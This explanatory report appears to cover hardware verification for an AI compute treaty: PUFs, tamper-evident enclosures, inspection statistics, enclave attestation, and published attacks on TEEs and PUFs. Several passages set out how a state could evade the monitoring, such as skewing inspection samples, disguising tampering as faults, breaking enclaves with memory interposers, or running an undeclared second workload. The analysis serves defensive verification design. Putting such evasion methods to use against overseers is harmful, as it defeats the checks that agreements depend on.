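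A strong PUF would let B check the gateway's identity without a private key or a certificate from the manufacturer. Before the gateway went to A, B's engineers could record its responses to 10,000 random challenges and keep them secret. They could later check its identity with one of those challenges that they had not yet used for a check. But A would have the gateway on its own premises and could put as many challenges to it as it liked.

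The best-known strong PUF on a chip is the arbiter PUF. *Exploring Delay-Based PUFs for Energy-Efficient Low-Overhead Security of Wearable Devices* (2026) describes it as two rows of switches. The signal races along two paths, and the challenge sets the switches that determine each path. A circuit at the end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which path was faster. With 64 stages there are 2^64 possible challenges, but the delays simply add up, so a short formula gives every response:

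response = sign(w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + w₆₅Φ₆₅)

Each Φ is +1 or −1 and follows from the challenge. The 65 values of w represent the delays in that particular chip. Anyone who estimates these values accurately enough can predict the chip's answers without having the chip.

Rührmair and colleagues did this with standard machine-learning methods on an ordinary desktop computer. Their attack needs a sample of challenges and responses, which an attacker can collect during brief access to the device or by eavesdropping on B's checks. From 18,050 pairs, they predicted a 64-stage arbiter PUF with 99.9 per cent accuracy after 0.6 seconds of training. They also found a rule for how many pairs an attacker needs:

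number of pairs ≈ 0.5 × (stages + 1) ÷ error rate

For 64 stages and a 5 per cent error rate, the rule gives 650 challenge-response pairs, and the experiment needed 640. Real arbiter PUFs repeat their own responses only about 95 per cent of the time when temperature and voltage vary, so the better models predicted the responses more reliably than the hardware could repeat them.

Those responses were simulated. When the researchers added errors to the data for more complicated designs, the attack still worked but needed three or four times as many pairs. A follow-up by Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, extended the work to real chips.

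One design intended to be stronger runs several arbiter PUFs side by side and combines their responses with XOR. The 2010 attack took under four minutes on four 64-stage arbiters, about two hours on five and 31 hours on six. Adding more arbiters would slow the attacker further, but it also makes the device unreliable. If each arbiter repeats its response 95 per cent of the time, the combined response of six repeats only about 77 per cent of the time.

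A better countermeasure keeps the raw responses inside the chip and releases only a hash of them. The chip then has to correct errors before hashing, as an SRAM PUF does, and an attacker has to probe the chip's internal signals to get any training data. *InterPUF* (2026) uses this approach for chips assembled from several smaller pieces, and also scrambles the challenges. A standard statistical method could still model its plain arbiter circuits if given the raw responses. The paper attributes the protection in normal use to the withheld data, not to the circuit being hard to model. Karimian's August 2026 survey still lists modelling attacks among the problems that PUF designers must solve.

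This removes most of the reason to use a strong PUF in the gateway. If the raw responses must stay inside the device, B can no longer rely on a simple physical measurement and has to trust the circuits that correct and hash the responses. An SRAM PUF with a signing key requires similar trust, but it lets B check any number of reports without using up a secret table.

### Copying an SRAM PUF

Manufacturers have also preferred SRAM PUFs. SRAM is already on almost every chip, whereas arbiter PUFs need extra circuits. Helfmeier and colleagues cite two early products from 2013 that used SRAM PUFs to store keys, a smart-card chip from NXP and a security product from Microsemi. The international standard ISO/IEC 20897, published in two parts in 2020 and 2022, sets out security requirements for PUFs and ways to test them.

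Modelling attacks don't work on an SRAM PUF, because each cell settles more or less independently and knowing one cell's value tells an attacker almost nothing about the next. The attacker needs physical access to the cells, which requires having the chip and the kind of equipment that manufacturers use to investigate faulty chips. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits on a chip, to turn another device into a physical clone of their experimental SRAM PUF, with an identical response. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* also includes an image, made with a laser, that shows the complete start-up contents of a microcontroller's memory.

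The name "unclonable" is therefore misleading for this type of PUF. *Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) concludes that SRAM PUFs "marginally improve security" over conventional key storage. These experiments used old or purpose-built devices. The microcontroller had 180-nanometre features, and a modern chip's far smaller cells should be harder to see with the same laser. But equipment has improved since 2013, and A's laboratories could buy copies of the chip to practise on.

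The SRAM PUF also barely reacted to the attackers' tampering. According to Helfmeier and colleagues, an attacker can remove up to 99 per cent of the chip's thickness without changing the response. They attribute this to manufacturers' need for products that start reliably in heat and cold, since a pattern that survives those conditions tends to survive tampering too. They propose making the response depend on the condition of the whole device, for instance with a protective coating that is part of the PUF, so that damage to the coating destroys the key.

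A thief can also bypass the PUF. Petrie and Aarne point out that whenever the chip rebuilds the key, the key passes along wires and sits in registers, where fine probes or a laser could read it. A PUF that can generate many keys would avoid exposing the same one repeatedly, but the chip still needs one particular key each time it decrypts its stored data. The SRAM PUF protects a gateway that a thief steals from a warehouse and examines without switching it on, but it does much less against A, which has the gateway running all year.

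### Who vouches for the device

Gloria Z is partly right to suggest that relying on the manufacturer's keys ultimately requires trust unless a method such as a PUF binds each identity to its chip. A chip with a PUF can create its own key, so the manufacturer has no list of private keys for a spy to steal. But a chip that generates its own fused key has the same advantage, and a PUF does not guarantee that the manufacturer never sees the key. *Secret Key Agreement with Physical Unclonable Functions* (2020) distinguishes keys generated from the PUF from keys that somebody chooses and then ties to the PUF with helper data, and notes that it may be practical to let a trusted party choose. If the manufacturer is that party, it knows every key.

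| | Fused key | Key from an SRAM PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the key at the factory | The factory's computer, if it generates the key | Anyone who chooses the key or reads the raw memory pattern |
| What the chip holds with the power off | The key | Transistor differences and helper data |
| Where the key is during use | Registers and internal wires | Registers and internal wires |
| What a dishonest manufacturer could keep | A copy of the key | A copy of the pattern or the key |
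| Who tells B that the public key is genuine | A certificate authority or witnesses to enrolment | A certificate authority or witnesses to enrolment |

The last row is the main difficulty with the claim. B sees only a public key remotely, and can't tell whether it came from a PUF or a laptop. Someone has to tell B that the key came from a real gateway. If that is the manufacturer's certificate authority, it can certify a laptop's key just as easily, however good the PUFs in the genuine devices are.

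A dishonest manufacturer could also fake the PUF. It could fit a circuit that calculates each chip's pattern from the serial number and a secret formula, then adds random errors. The chips would pass every test of reliability and uniqueness, and the manufacturer could calculate all their keys. *TroPUF* (2026) studies a related danger, malicious circuits hidden among the components of four kinds of arbiter PUF. Measuring a PUF's responses cannot rule out a well-made fake, so B's engineers would have to check sample chips against a published design, as in the FlexHEG proposal.

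A and B can at least avoid relying on a single certificate authority. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia already supports checking a chip's identity offline, and that the manufacturer would normally supply the table of public keys for these checks. For an agreement between states, they suggest that every party monitoring the manufacturing should publish its own table, so that outsiders can compare them. Engineers from A and B would watch each gateway on the production line generate its key and display the public half, and both teams would record the public key with the serial number. B would then accept a report only if the gateway's public key was in B's own table, and A could show outsiders that the same key was in both tables.

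Witnesses can do this for fused keys just as well as for PUFs. Neither side should know the private key, because A would want to be sure that B could not forge a report accusing A of cheating. Gloria Z also mentions involving more keys so that trust does not rest on one party. A gateway could contain two security chips, one from a manufacturer that A trusts and one from a manufacturer that B trusts, and both would have to sign every report, so a forger would need both keys.

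Joint enrolment would also let B detect if somebody swapped the gateway for another device on its way to A's data centre. The replacement would not have the enrolled key, so B would notice at the first report. If somebody opened the real gateway and added a probe, its SRAM PUF would probably still produce the right key, so B would have to look for signs of tampering on the casing.

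## Making tampering visible: enclosures, seals and inspections

A owns the building, so its engineers can spend months alone with the gateway between B's visits. B can only arrange for an intrusion to leave a mark, or for the device to erase its keys as soon as an intrusion begins. Most designs use several layers of protection, because a well-equipped laboratory can probably get through any single layer.

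### Seals, sensors and guards

The cheapest layer is a seal across the joint of the casing. B's inspector records the seal's number and the random pattern in its material, then checks both on the next visit. A's engineers could lift the seal intact, copy it, or cut through the casing elsewhere and repair the hole. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. Seals therefore suit a large fleet better than a single gateway on the network link.

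A seal can also make inspection harder. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for the company's key-storage devices, describes one model with its electronics set in hard epoxy. The epoxy resists tools and would show any damage, but inspectors can't see it without breaking the seal on the outer case. B's engineers would need a window in the case, or a plan to break and replace some seals at each visit.

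The casing slows an attacker down and can block radio signals that leak information. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks around the machines that process protected models. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) also proposes that the security perimeter emit ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to mask any signals that still escape.

A fine mesh of conductive tracks under the casing can cover the whole device while a circuit monitors the mesh's resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts a track breaks the connection, and one that slips between two tracks may still change the capacitance. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) uses radio waves instead. One antenna transmits inside the case, another receives, and an alarm goes off if the signal differs too much from a stored reference. Petrie and Aarne point out that its detection tests used only metallic probes. Shaygan Tabar,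 Kortz and colleagues (2025) add that moving fans can change the signal when nobody has touched the machine.

Some attacks leave the mesh intact. A could shine a laser into the device, disturb its voltage, or freeze it so that its memory keeps its contents longer after the power is cut. The device therefore needs sensors for light, radiation, voltage, temperature and the rate of temperature change. Petrie and Aarne suggest that several sensors should each be able to trigger the response, so that A cannot disable the whole system by defeating one part.

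When the sensors detect tampering, the device usually erases its keys, so it can no longer sign reports. A battery keeps the sensors running if A unplugs the device. Each device can also send a regular "all OK" signal, and B investigates if one fails to arrive.

If A has also made promises about how it will use its AI chips, the response has to disable the chips permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do this. Charged capacitors could send a destructive surge through the chip, and designers could probably add them to existing hardware. One-time switches spread throughout the chip would be more thorough, but only the chip's maker could include them. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports mixed results from tests of physically destroying GPUs. A product that did this would also need safety permits.

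Cameras and guards protect the space around the device. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch, and the cables of B's equipment. B would also install sensors that detect suspicious radio signals and sounds and send B only an alarm. A could insist that B's inspectors come from varied backgrounds and watch each other, so that nobody can quietly steal A's secrets.

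Enclosures, seals and inspections need not stop every leak. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* combines cheap enclosures, sensors, radio jamming and unannounced inspections in a guarded building. After a three-week study, its author expects the defender to have the advantage if the agreement can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits a second. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a 140-gigabyte model would take about seven years. But a text answer of a few hundred words would leak in seconds, so this limit protects much better against theft of the model than against its secret use.

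### A casing that produces the key

*The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) describes decades of devices that use battery power to monitor for tampering. The battery adds weight, makes the device less robust and complicates shipping. If it runs flat in storage, the device either loses its keys or stops detecting tampering.

*B-TREPID* (Immler et al., 2018) describes a battery-free envelope that surrounds the whole device and contains a mesh of electrodes. When the device starts, a circuit inside checks the mesh for broken tracks and short circuits, then measures its capacitances, which vary slightly from one envelope to the next. The circuit turns these measurements into a key, with error correction like that of an SRAM PUF, and uses the key to decrypt and authenticate the device's firmware.

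Suppose A's engineers drill through the envelope while the power is off. No sensor is running to detect it, but the hole changes the envelope's capacitances, so the circuit calculates a different key at the next start. The firmware stays encrypted, so the device does not start. To repair the damage, A would have to restore the capacitances almost exactly without a record of their original values.

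The error correction limits how small a hole the envelope can detect. Suppose the mesh has 256 crossings, each crossing supplies one bit, and the device can correct 20 wrong bits so that it still starts in the cold. A hole that changes the capacitance at four crossings alters at most four bits, so the device still produces the correct key. The separate check for broken tracks helps because it does not depend on the error correction. A finer mesh would also help, since the same hole would disturb more crossings.

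Like an SRAM PUF, the envelope gives less protection while the device is running. Petrie and Aarne say producing a key from a PUF might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. A gateway that runs all year would therefore need both the envelope and active sensors. Losing the key stops an AI chip only if the chip cannot work without the encrypted data. If that data is firmware shared by every chip, one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak a copy that unlocks them all.

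Later designs are easier to make or fit. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* presents a similar cover made with ordinary flexible circuit boards, which factories already mass-produce. In *Enclosure-PUF*, Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte apply the idea to off-the-shelf computers by measuring how radio waves travel inside the case. They describe their method as easy to retrofit.

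### What the highest certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. At level 4, the highest for physical security, an envelope around the device must detect attempts to cut, drill, grind or dissolve a way in from any direction. If it detects one, the device must immediately erase its unprotected keys. The device must also protect itself when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range, and resist faults caused by an attacker.

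In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products on sale with the top FIPS 140 rating, level 4, all from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. *Private Machines*, a page in HashiCorp's partner directory, describes one of the products as the first cloud server certified to level 4, under the earlier FIPS 140-2. So an enclosure can protect a whole server, at least one that gives off far less heat than a rack of AI chips.

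The certificate gives B only limited assurance. It covers the secrets inside the envelope, but A could leave the envelope alone and send its traffic through another cable. The standard does not require a tampered device to disable the AI chip beside it. An accredited laboratory tests the design, but B learns little from those tests about what a state's best engineers could do with unlimited time, or whether the manufacturer hid a defect in the chips. The tests also don't cover what has happened to the unit in A's building since it left the factory. Because agencies of the United States and Canada run the certification programme, a rival government might not trust the certificate.

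### Fitting an enclosure to AI hardware

The FlexHEG proposal leaves the type and size of the enclosure open. A tamper-evident enclosure is probably the quickest to build, because it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and designers could add a PUF or active sensors later. The enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of chips, a rack or the whole building.

A chip-sized enclosure would probably force an attacker to use specialised equipment such as an ion beam, and the manufacturer could fit it early in production. But Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so an enclosure between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure can contain the cooler too, but air cooling needs holes, and an attacker can push a probe through a hole. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the holes with metal-coated foam that lets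 air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and using radio to detect changes in the foam's shape. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

Larger enclosures are also easier to fit to existing machines, especially if they match a standard rack. But breaking into one exposes every chip inside, and the more chips it contains, the sooner one is likely to fail. Suppose each chip independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing during the enclosure's lifetime. The chance that all 72 chips in a rack survive is only 2.5 per cent (0.95^72). If the rack starts with 80 chips and needs 72, it has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting without anyone opening it to replace a chip. Petrie and Aarne say spare chips work better in systems like Nvidia's NVL72, where the chips connect through a central hub, than in Google's grid of chips,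 where one failure disrupts the routes between others.

At least one company, TamperSec, is developing an enclosure specifically for AI hardware. In a LessWrong post recruiting engineers to design its tamper-detecting layers, jonathan h claims that the product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips" and so stops attackers from extracting model weights or disabling governance mechanisms. Cankaya and colleagues list TamperSec among the proposed solutions in their April 2026 paper, but cite only its website. TamperSec does not appear to have published any test results in 2026, so it is too early for B to rely on the claim. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof server enclosures as an unsolved research problem.

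### Telling a fault from an attack

More sensitive sensors detect smaller intrusions but also raise more false alarms. If A has 300 sealed racks and each raises one false alarm every ten years, A will have about 30 false alarms a year. If every alarm permanently disabled the chips in that rack, A would lose a tenth of its data centre each year to false alarms. A would be very unlikely to agree to that, so the early versions should probably only notify B and stop signing reports.

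Several sensors together make it harder for A to pass off an intrusion as a fault. A broken fan should raise the temperature across much of the rack, whereas a drilled hole changes a small patch of the mesh without affecting the temperature. But A's engineers could learn to make an attack look like an ordinary breakdown by practicing on a copy of the rack.

A and B could use their advance tests of ordinary faults to set a limit for unexplained alarms. If they expect 30 false alarms a year, chance alone would produce more than 41 in only about 2 per cent of years, so a total above 41 would justify an investigation. The limit also protects A, because *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* warns that equipment built by B could leak secret information by failing on purpose, one bit per failure.

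But A could open five racks in a year, and the total of about 35 alarms would look normal. B can counter this by having a laboratory take apart a random sample of the racks that raised alarms. If the laboratory always recognises tampering and examines one in five of these racks, the chance that all five attacks go undetected is 33 per cent. If it examines half of them, the chance falls to 3 per cent.

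### An inspection from start to finish

Inspectors need something to compare the device with. Before the gateway enters A's building, engineers from both sides would photograph, X-ray and weigh it, and record its seals, mesh measurements and public key. It contains none of A's data at that stage, so A has little reason to object to a close look. B would keep a few identical units as references. MITRE's *Physical Enclosure Hardening*, guidance from a US non-profit research organisation, recommends recording maintenance on the enclosure. B could then use these records to check whether a new scratch or a replaced screw matches a repair that both sides knew about.

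On the day of the inspection, A and B draw the units at random, and B's inspectors go straight to them. Nobody from A should touch a drawn unit before the inspectors arrive. The inspectors have each unit produce a signed statement of its software, then compare its seals, weight and measurements with the original record. Most units can return to service after this.

The inspectors take a few units away to examine more closely. A will want to erase its data first, and can do so in front of B's inspectors once they have the signed statement. This is safe for B because erasing data does not remove a probe or fill a hole. A spare that both sides have already recorded replaces each unit taken. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends making even simple optical parts easy to swap, so that inspectors can take them to a laboratory with almost no notice.

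Engineers from both sides then take the unit apart in the laboratory. They remove the casing and the mesh layer by layer, look for repaired tracks or added wires, and compare the circuit board and sample chips with the published design. This can reveal tampering that no outside measurement would show, but it destroys the unit. Both sides must be present throughout, or A could claim that B planted the evidence.

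### How much 3,000 clean inspections prove

If a fraction p of the units is faulty, the chance that n random checks find nothing is (1 − p)^n. B can ask how large p could be before a clean result becomes surprising, and 5 per cent is the usual threshold:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

If inspectors find no faults in 3,000 checks, they can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is at most 0.1 per cent. For n checks with no faults, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n.

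Even so, 0.1 per cent of 100,000 devices is 100 devices. The calculation also assumes that every check detects any tampering present. If inspectors notice only half of all tampering, the same clean result supports only an upper limit of 0.2 per cent. Taking apart 3,000 units at $30,000 each would cost $90 million, so most checks would have to be the quicker kind, which miss more tampering.

If A needs to tamper with only one gateway, B should inspect all of them rather than a sample. Inspecting 20 of 200 gives B a 10 per cent chance of picking the altered one. With a fresh draw of 20 every month, B would need 29 months to reach a 95 per cent chance of having picked it at least once.

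The formula also fails if A can influence which units B inspects. Suppose A has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 devices, or 1 per cent. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 of them, and the chance of it containing none is less than one in a trillion. But if the agreement lets A postpone up to 2 per cent of inspections because a unit is under repair, A can postpone 60 inspections and needs to postpone only 30. B then finds the other 2,970 units clean and concludes that the fault rate is at most 0.1 per cent, when it is actually 1 per cent. Inspecting more units would not help, because the number of permitted postponements grows with the sample.

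A could get the same result by leaving the altered units off the list, predicting the draw, or learning the date early enough to swap them. B should therefore draw from its own record of every enrolled device. To make the draw fair, A and B could use the kind of coin-flip protocol that Cankaya and colleagues use to generate random numbers for their gateway. Each side commits to a long random number by sending the other side a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, which are combined to determine which units to inspect. A could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the result, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a failed inspection.

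B should treat postponed inspections the same way until someone examines the units. With 30 failures among 3,000 draws, B could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the fault rate is below about 1.4 per cent, which would be true in this example.

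## Running the gateway's software in a secure enclave

A gateway that passes every inspection could still run the wrong software between B's visits. If the gateway's checking program runs in a secure enclave, B can check remotely that the right program is running. A could also run its AI models in enclaves on its servers, and each server would have to prove what software it had loaded before the gateway let a model through. Most practical experience comes from running AI models in enclaves, which companies already do to keep customers' data private.

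### One attestation, step by step

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes an example of attestation in detail. WhatsApp users can ask an AI model on Meta's servers to summarise their messages. Before sending the messages, the user's phone checks that the server is a genuine enclave running published software. B's computer could check A's gateway in the same way.

B's computer first sends a fresh random number. Software in the enclave creates a new pair of keys for the connection and requests a report from the processor. On AMD's server chips, a small security processor has already hashed the enclave's firmware, operating system core and start-up settings. It puts this hash, called the measurement, in the report along with the version numbers of the chip's own firmware. It also includes hashes that cover the new public key and B's random number, then signs the report with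 a key unique to the chip.

B's computer ends the connection if any of these checks fails:

- The signature is valid, and a chain of certificates links the chip's key to AMD's root key.
- The random number is the one B just sent.
- The firmware is at least as new as the oldest version B accepts.
- The measurement matches the hash of the software that A and B approved.
- The public key in the report is the one securing the connection. Otherwise, A could forward a genuine report from an honest gateway while B's computer was talking to a different machine.

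So far, B has only learned what software is running. To enforce the result, someone has to withhold a secret until the checks succeed. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a design in which the secret is the key that decrypts a model's weights. The enclave sends its attestation to a key service. If the attestation passes the service's checks, the service encrypts the key with the enclave's temporary public key and sends the encrypted key back. If someone has altered the enclave's software, the measurement doesn't match the expected value and the service doesn't send the key, so the weights stay encrypted.

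This protects a model's owner from the company that runs the servers, but A may both own the model and run the servers. If A trained the model, it probably has an unencrypted copy and could run it even if the key service withheld the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies for especially dangerous models: destroying the unencrypted copy as soon as the model is ready, or training the model inside an enclave so that even its owner never has the weights.

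The key service is most convenient to run in the model owner's cloud account, but anyone who takes over that account can change the rules for releasing the key and decrypt the weights. The service could instead run inside the enclave and create the key there. A and B should prefer this, because the measurement would then cover those rules and neither side could change them secretly.

B also has to know which software a measurement stands for. Its engineers can review the source code, but the machine runs a compiled version, and whoever compiles it could add something. The best solution is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. A and B would each compile the gateway's software and compare hashes. Gloria Z notes that most software is not yet built this way. Reproducible builds should be easier for a small gateway program than for a complete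 AI service.

### From one program to many GPUs

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a single program. Everything else on the machine, including the operating system, stays outside the enclave. Early versions had little memory, and developers had to write programs specially for them.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one server and can normally read their memory. When TDX or SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine, it is called a confidential virtual machine, and the hypervisor can read its memory only in encrypted form. Existing software runs in one with few changes, so most AI services use this type of enclave. The disadvantage is that the enclave includes the operating system and any flaws in it. For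 a gateway that mostly computes hashes and signs reports, protecting only the gateway program would leave B less code to review.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security tried SGX for a purpose close to B's. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a prototype that lets one party lease a model to another. The borrower runs the model on its own machines but cannot read the weights, and the owner receives reliable usage figures and can switch the model off. The developers warned that the prototype was not ready for real use because it ran on ordinary processors, which are slow for AI, and was open to some hardware attacks.

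Nvidia's H100 GPU addressed the speed problem with its own confidential mode. In Meta's system, the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU at start-up and compares it with reference values from Nvidia. If they match, the virtual machine sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU; otherwise it shuts down. B would not have to inspect the GPU separately, because the virtual machine's measurement covers the code that checks the GPU. If the measurement is right, B knows that the check took place.

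Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a fallback for GPUs without a confidential mode. The server gives the enclave exclusive access to the GPU, but data travels between the enclave and the GPU unencrypted, so A could intercept it.

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange data constantly. Meta acknowledges that the H100 encrypts neither its memory nor the NVLink connections between GPUs. It considers the risk limited because the memory shares a package with the processor and nobody sells equipment that can tap such fast connections. That judgment is reasonable for a messaging service, but A's government could build the equipment itself. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt NVLink traffic, which removes the weakness in the connections between GPUs.

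Encryption slows the system mainly when data moves between the ordinary processor and the GPU. If encryption limited that transfer to 10 gigabytes a second, a 140-gigabyte model would take 14 seconds to load, but only once. A prompt of a few kilobytes would take about a millionth of a second to transfer. The slowdown should therefore be small for a model that stays loaded and larger for a server that keeps swapping models. Gloria Z expects some slowdown and notes that researchers have tried enclave-based verification only with small models on ordinary processors. The main cryptographic alternative, a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced an answer, slows the model by several orders of magnitude.

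### Apple, WhatsApp and other deployed systems

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Gloria Z groups it with services from WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil, all already in use. In each service, the user's device checks an attestation and then encrypts the request so that only the attested machine can read it. The companies also publish records or code that let outsiders check what the attested software does. A treaty inspector could request the same attestations without seeing any user's data.

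WhatsApp's system has two features that would help B. First, Meta records the hash of every software release in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, and the phone rejects any software that is missing from the log. Meta therefore cannot secretly run a special version for one user. The log also includes hashes of the AI models, but the weights stay private.

The second feature hides users' identities until after the system has chosen a server, so that Meta cannot direct a particular person to a compromised machine. B has a similar problem, since A could send every request from B's inspectors to a few compliant servers. B's requests should look like everyone else's, or B should choose the servers itself.

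But Meta's list of threats leaves out collusion with AMD or Nvidia, which B cannot rule out.

### Inputs missing from the measurement

A measurement covers only what the chip hashes, so the attestation stays the same if the enclave later reads something else that changes its behaviour. Suppose the gateway reads a settings file after the measurement, and one line in the file turns the whitelist check on or off. A could turn the check off, and B would still receive the expected hash.

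The security company Trail of Bits found a flaw of this kind in WhatsApp's system. Its review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, found in 12 weeks of work. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the system loaded some settings after the measurement. Someone inside Meta could have used those settings to make the enclave run malicious code that copied every message, without the phone detecting it. Meta now limits what the settings may contain and rejects dangerous ones.

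The measurement also omitted the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, so an attacker who controlled the hypervisor could have listed a fake device with permission to read the enclave's memory. Meta fixed this by checking the tables during start-up.

The other two flaws were in how the phone checked the report. The phone trusted the version number that the firmware reported, so compromised old firmware could have passed as new. The phone now checks that number against AMD's certificate. The report also contained no random number from the phone, so an attacker who had broken into one enclave could have reused its report and the keys stolen from it indefinitely, on a fake server anywhere.

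Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly before launch. It left the other eight, all minor, unfixed and explained why. NCC Group (2025), another security company, spent 115 person-days on its own review. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities across the two reports. These were errors in how Meta used the technology, and Trail of Bits expects other companies to make similar ones. A and B should therefore pay for several independent reviews and test how the gateway responds to false inputs.

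Even a complete measurement describes only how the enclave started. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who later takes control of the operating system can replace programs without changing the measurement. The usual defence is to leave out of the enclave everything it does not need, such as remote login and tools for installing software.

### Attacks on the memory connection

The attacks that matter most for A and B need physical access to the server. The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to main memory, which sits on modules that plug into the circuit board. In 2025, researchers defeated this protection with interposers, small devices that sit between a memory module and its slot.

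*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of the attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, to a design choice in current server chips, which always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same scrambled text as long as the key stays the same. If one location holds either "yes" or "no", an observer can see when the answer changes, and once they know what one scrambled text means, they can read every later answer. An older version of SGX for consumer computers resisted such attacks by mixing in a value that changed with every write.

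Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which Intel describes as building a dictionary that translates encrypted data into unencrypted data. A team from KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and Durham University developed Battering RAM, which makes two memory addresses point to the same place. KU Leuven says the Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros, and Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

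Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then extended their work to the newer DDR5 with an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that it exposed keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. With the stolen keys, an attacker could also defeat Nvidia's confidential mode and run AI workloads without protection. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust.

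*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP chips that uses only software and needs no access to the circuit board. AMD combines a secret in each chip with the firmware version to create the key that signs reports, so that a chip with old firmware cannot pass as updated. The attack extracts that secret. Anyone who has it could presumably calculate the signing key for whatever version B demands, which would defeat the version check that Meta added after its audit. B should reject reports from that generation of chips.

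TDXRay, also a software attack, lets whoever runs the server trace which parts of memory a TDX machine uses.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Memory connection | Up to $1,000 | Data and attestation keys in Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | Memory connection | About $50 | Memory protected by Intel SGX, which attackers could read and change, and data protected by AMD SEV-SNP |
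| TEE.fail | Memory connection | Similar to the earlier attacks | Keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and through them Nvidia's confidential mode |
| Root secret extraction | Software on the server | No special equipment | Secret behind the report-signing key in first-generation SEV-SNP chips |
| TDXRay | Software on the server | No special equipment | Patterns of memory use in Intel TDX |

The chip makers do not plan to defend current chips against the physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD says it will release no mitigations for a similar physical attack, for the same reason. A firmware update would not be enough, because *TEE Anchor* says a fix requires changing the encryption circuits inside the processor. AMD also places the methods behind TDXRay outside its threat model. AMD's *TDXRay* advises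 developers to follow existing good practice, such as writing programs whose timing does not depend on secret data.

### Why physical access matters so much here

The chip makers' position makes sense for their usual customers. A bank that rents a cloud server mainly worries about hackers and dishonest administrators, who rarely get near the circuit board. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack because somebody has to install the interposer. It proposes that an organisation, as well as the chip maker, should vouch for particular machines.

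The guards in A's data centre work for A, and A's engineers could fit an interposer to the gateway with their government's approval. B therefore lacks the guarantee that the bank relies on. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but the 2025 attacks contradict that claim for the main server chips.

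B could respond in two ways. The first is to accept reports only from enrolled gateways. If B accepted any genuine AMD chip, A could buy one, extract its key in a laboratory and use it to sign false reports. Trail of Bits raised a related concern about WhatsApp, and Meta now publishes a list of the machines it has authorised. If B kept such a list, A would have to attack a gateway on it.

The second is to put the memory inside the gateway's tamper-responding enclosure, so that A cannot reach the slots without triggering the sensors. The enclave's security then depends on the enclosure, because if A gets through the casing undetected, $1,000 of equipment may be enough to break the enclave. A gateway designed from scratch could also keep its keys and its small program in memory on the processor itself, leaving no exposed connection to tap.

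### The undeclared second workload

Even if none of these attacks works and every enclave in A's data centre runs approved software, B could still miss a forbidden training run, because each attestation covers only one enclave. Gloria Z calls this "the gaping hole in this plan". The hypervisor could start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring, and the isolation that protects the first machine would also prevent it from detecting the second.

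Say A declares that its 10,000 GPUs only answer questions with listed models, but it secretly uses 1 per cent of their capacity for training. If each GPU can do 10^15 operations a second, the secret run gets

0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second

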